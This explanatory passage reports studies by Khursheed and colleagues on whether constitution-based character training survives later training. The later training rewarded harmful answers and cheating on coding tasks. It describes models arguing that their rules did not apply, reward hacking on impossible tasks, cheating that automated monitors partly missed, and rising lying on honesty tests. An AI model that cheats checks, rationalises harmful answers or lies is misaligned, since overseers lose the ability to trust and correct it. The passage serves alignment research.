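The models' written reasoning did change. The character-trained models began 92% of their harmful answers by arguing that their rules did not apply, compared with 34% for the original model after the same training. One such argument was that a weapon was only a small one. The original model more often answered without any justification. The character-trained models' arguments were much the same whether the models had learned to justify their rules by their constitution or by American interests.

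These arguments did not stop the models from giving harmful answers, and reminding the models of their constitution did not bring the refusals back. The arguments could suggest that the rules still had some influence, since a model with no trace of a rule would have no reason to argue about it. But the models seem to have kept a habit of discussing the rules more than a disposition to follow them. Questionnaires produce a similar pattern, in which a model's statements about its values stay stable while its conduct changes.

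Khursheed and colleagues repeated the test with coding tasks that rewarded cheating. The original model's cheating rate on one set of impossible tasks rose from 3% to 38%, and the character-trained models also learned to cheat. Adding questions about the constitution to the training made no difference. Automated monitors caught a smaller share of the character-trained models' cheating on some tasks.

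Some effects of the character training lasted when the later reward did not discourage them. After learning to cheat at code, the character-trained models still cheated about half as often as the original model on the short written tasks. After learning to answer harmful requests, they lied barely more than before on an honesty test, while the original model's lying increased more. The preference in cheese also mostly lasted, but the preference for America often faded, even when the later training was unrelated to it.

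The two studies agree more than their conclusions suggest. In both, training aimed at a particular bad behaviour taught that behaviour despite the earlier character training, but did less damage in some other areas. Khursheed and colleagues suggest that earlier work may have reported lasting effects because the later training in those studies did not reward the opposite behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues, for example, found that the effects of training on Claude's constitution persisted through later reinforcement learning. Khursheed and colleagues also cite less encouraging studies, including one in which a small amount of conflicting data erased the effects of earlier training on alignment.

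The harmful-request experiment was contrived, as the researchers say. Half the messages in each training step carried the signal for misbehaviour, and each constitution went through character training only once. A developer is unlikely to reward harm so openly, but ordinary training can unintentionally work against a milder trait. If a coding reward depends only on whether the tests pass and how quickly, reading a log out of curiosity takes time and usually earns no reward. The developer would therefore need to repeat the debugging test on the finished model, because a good result straight after character training may no longer hold.
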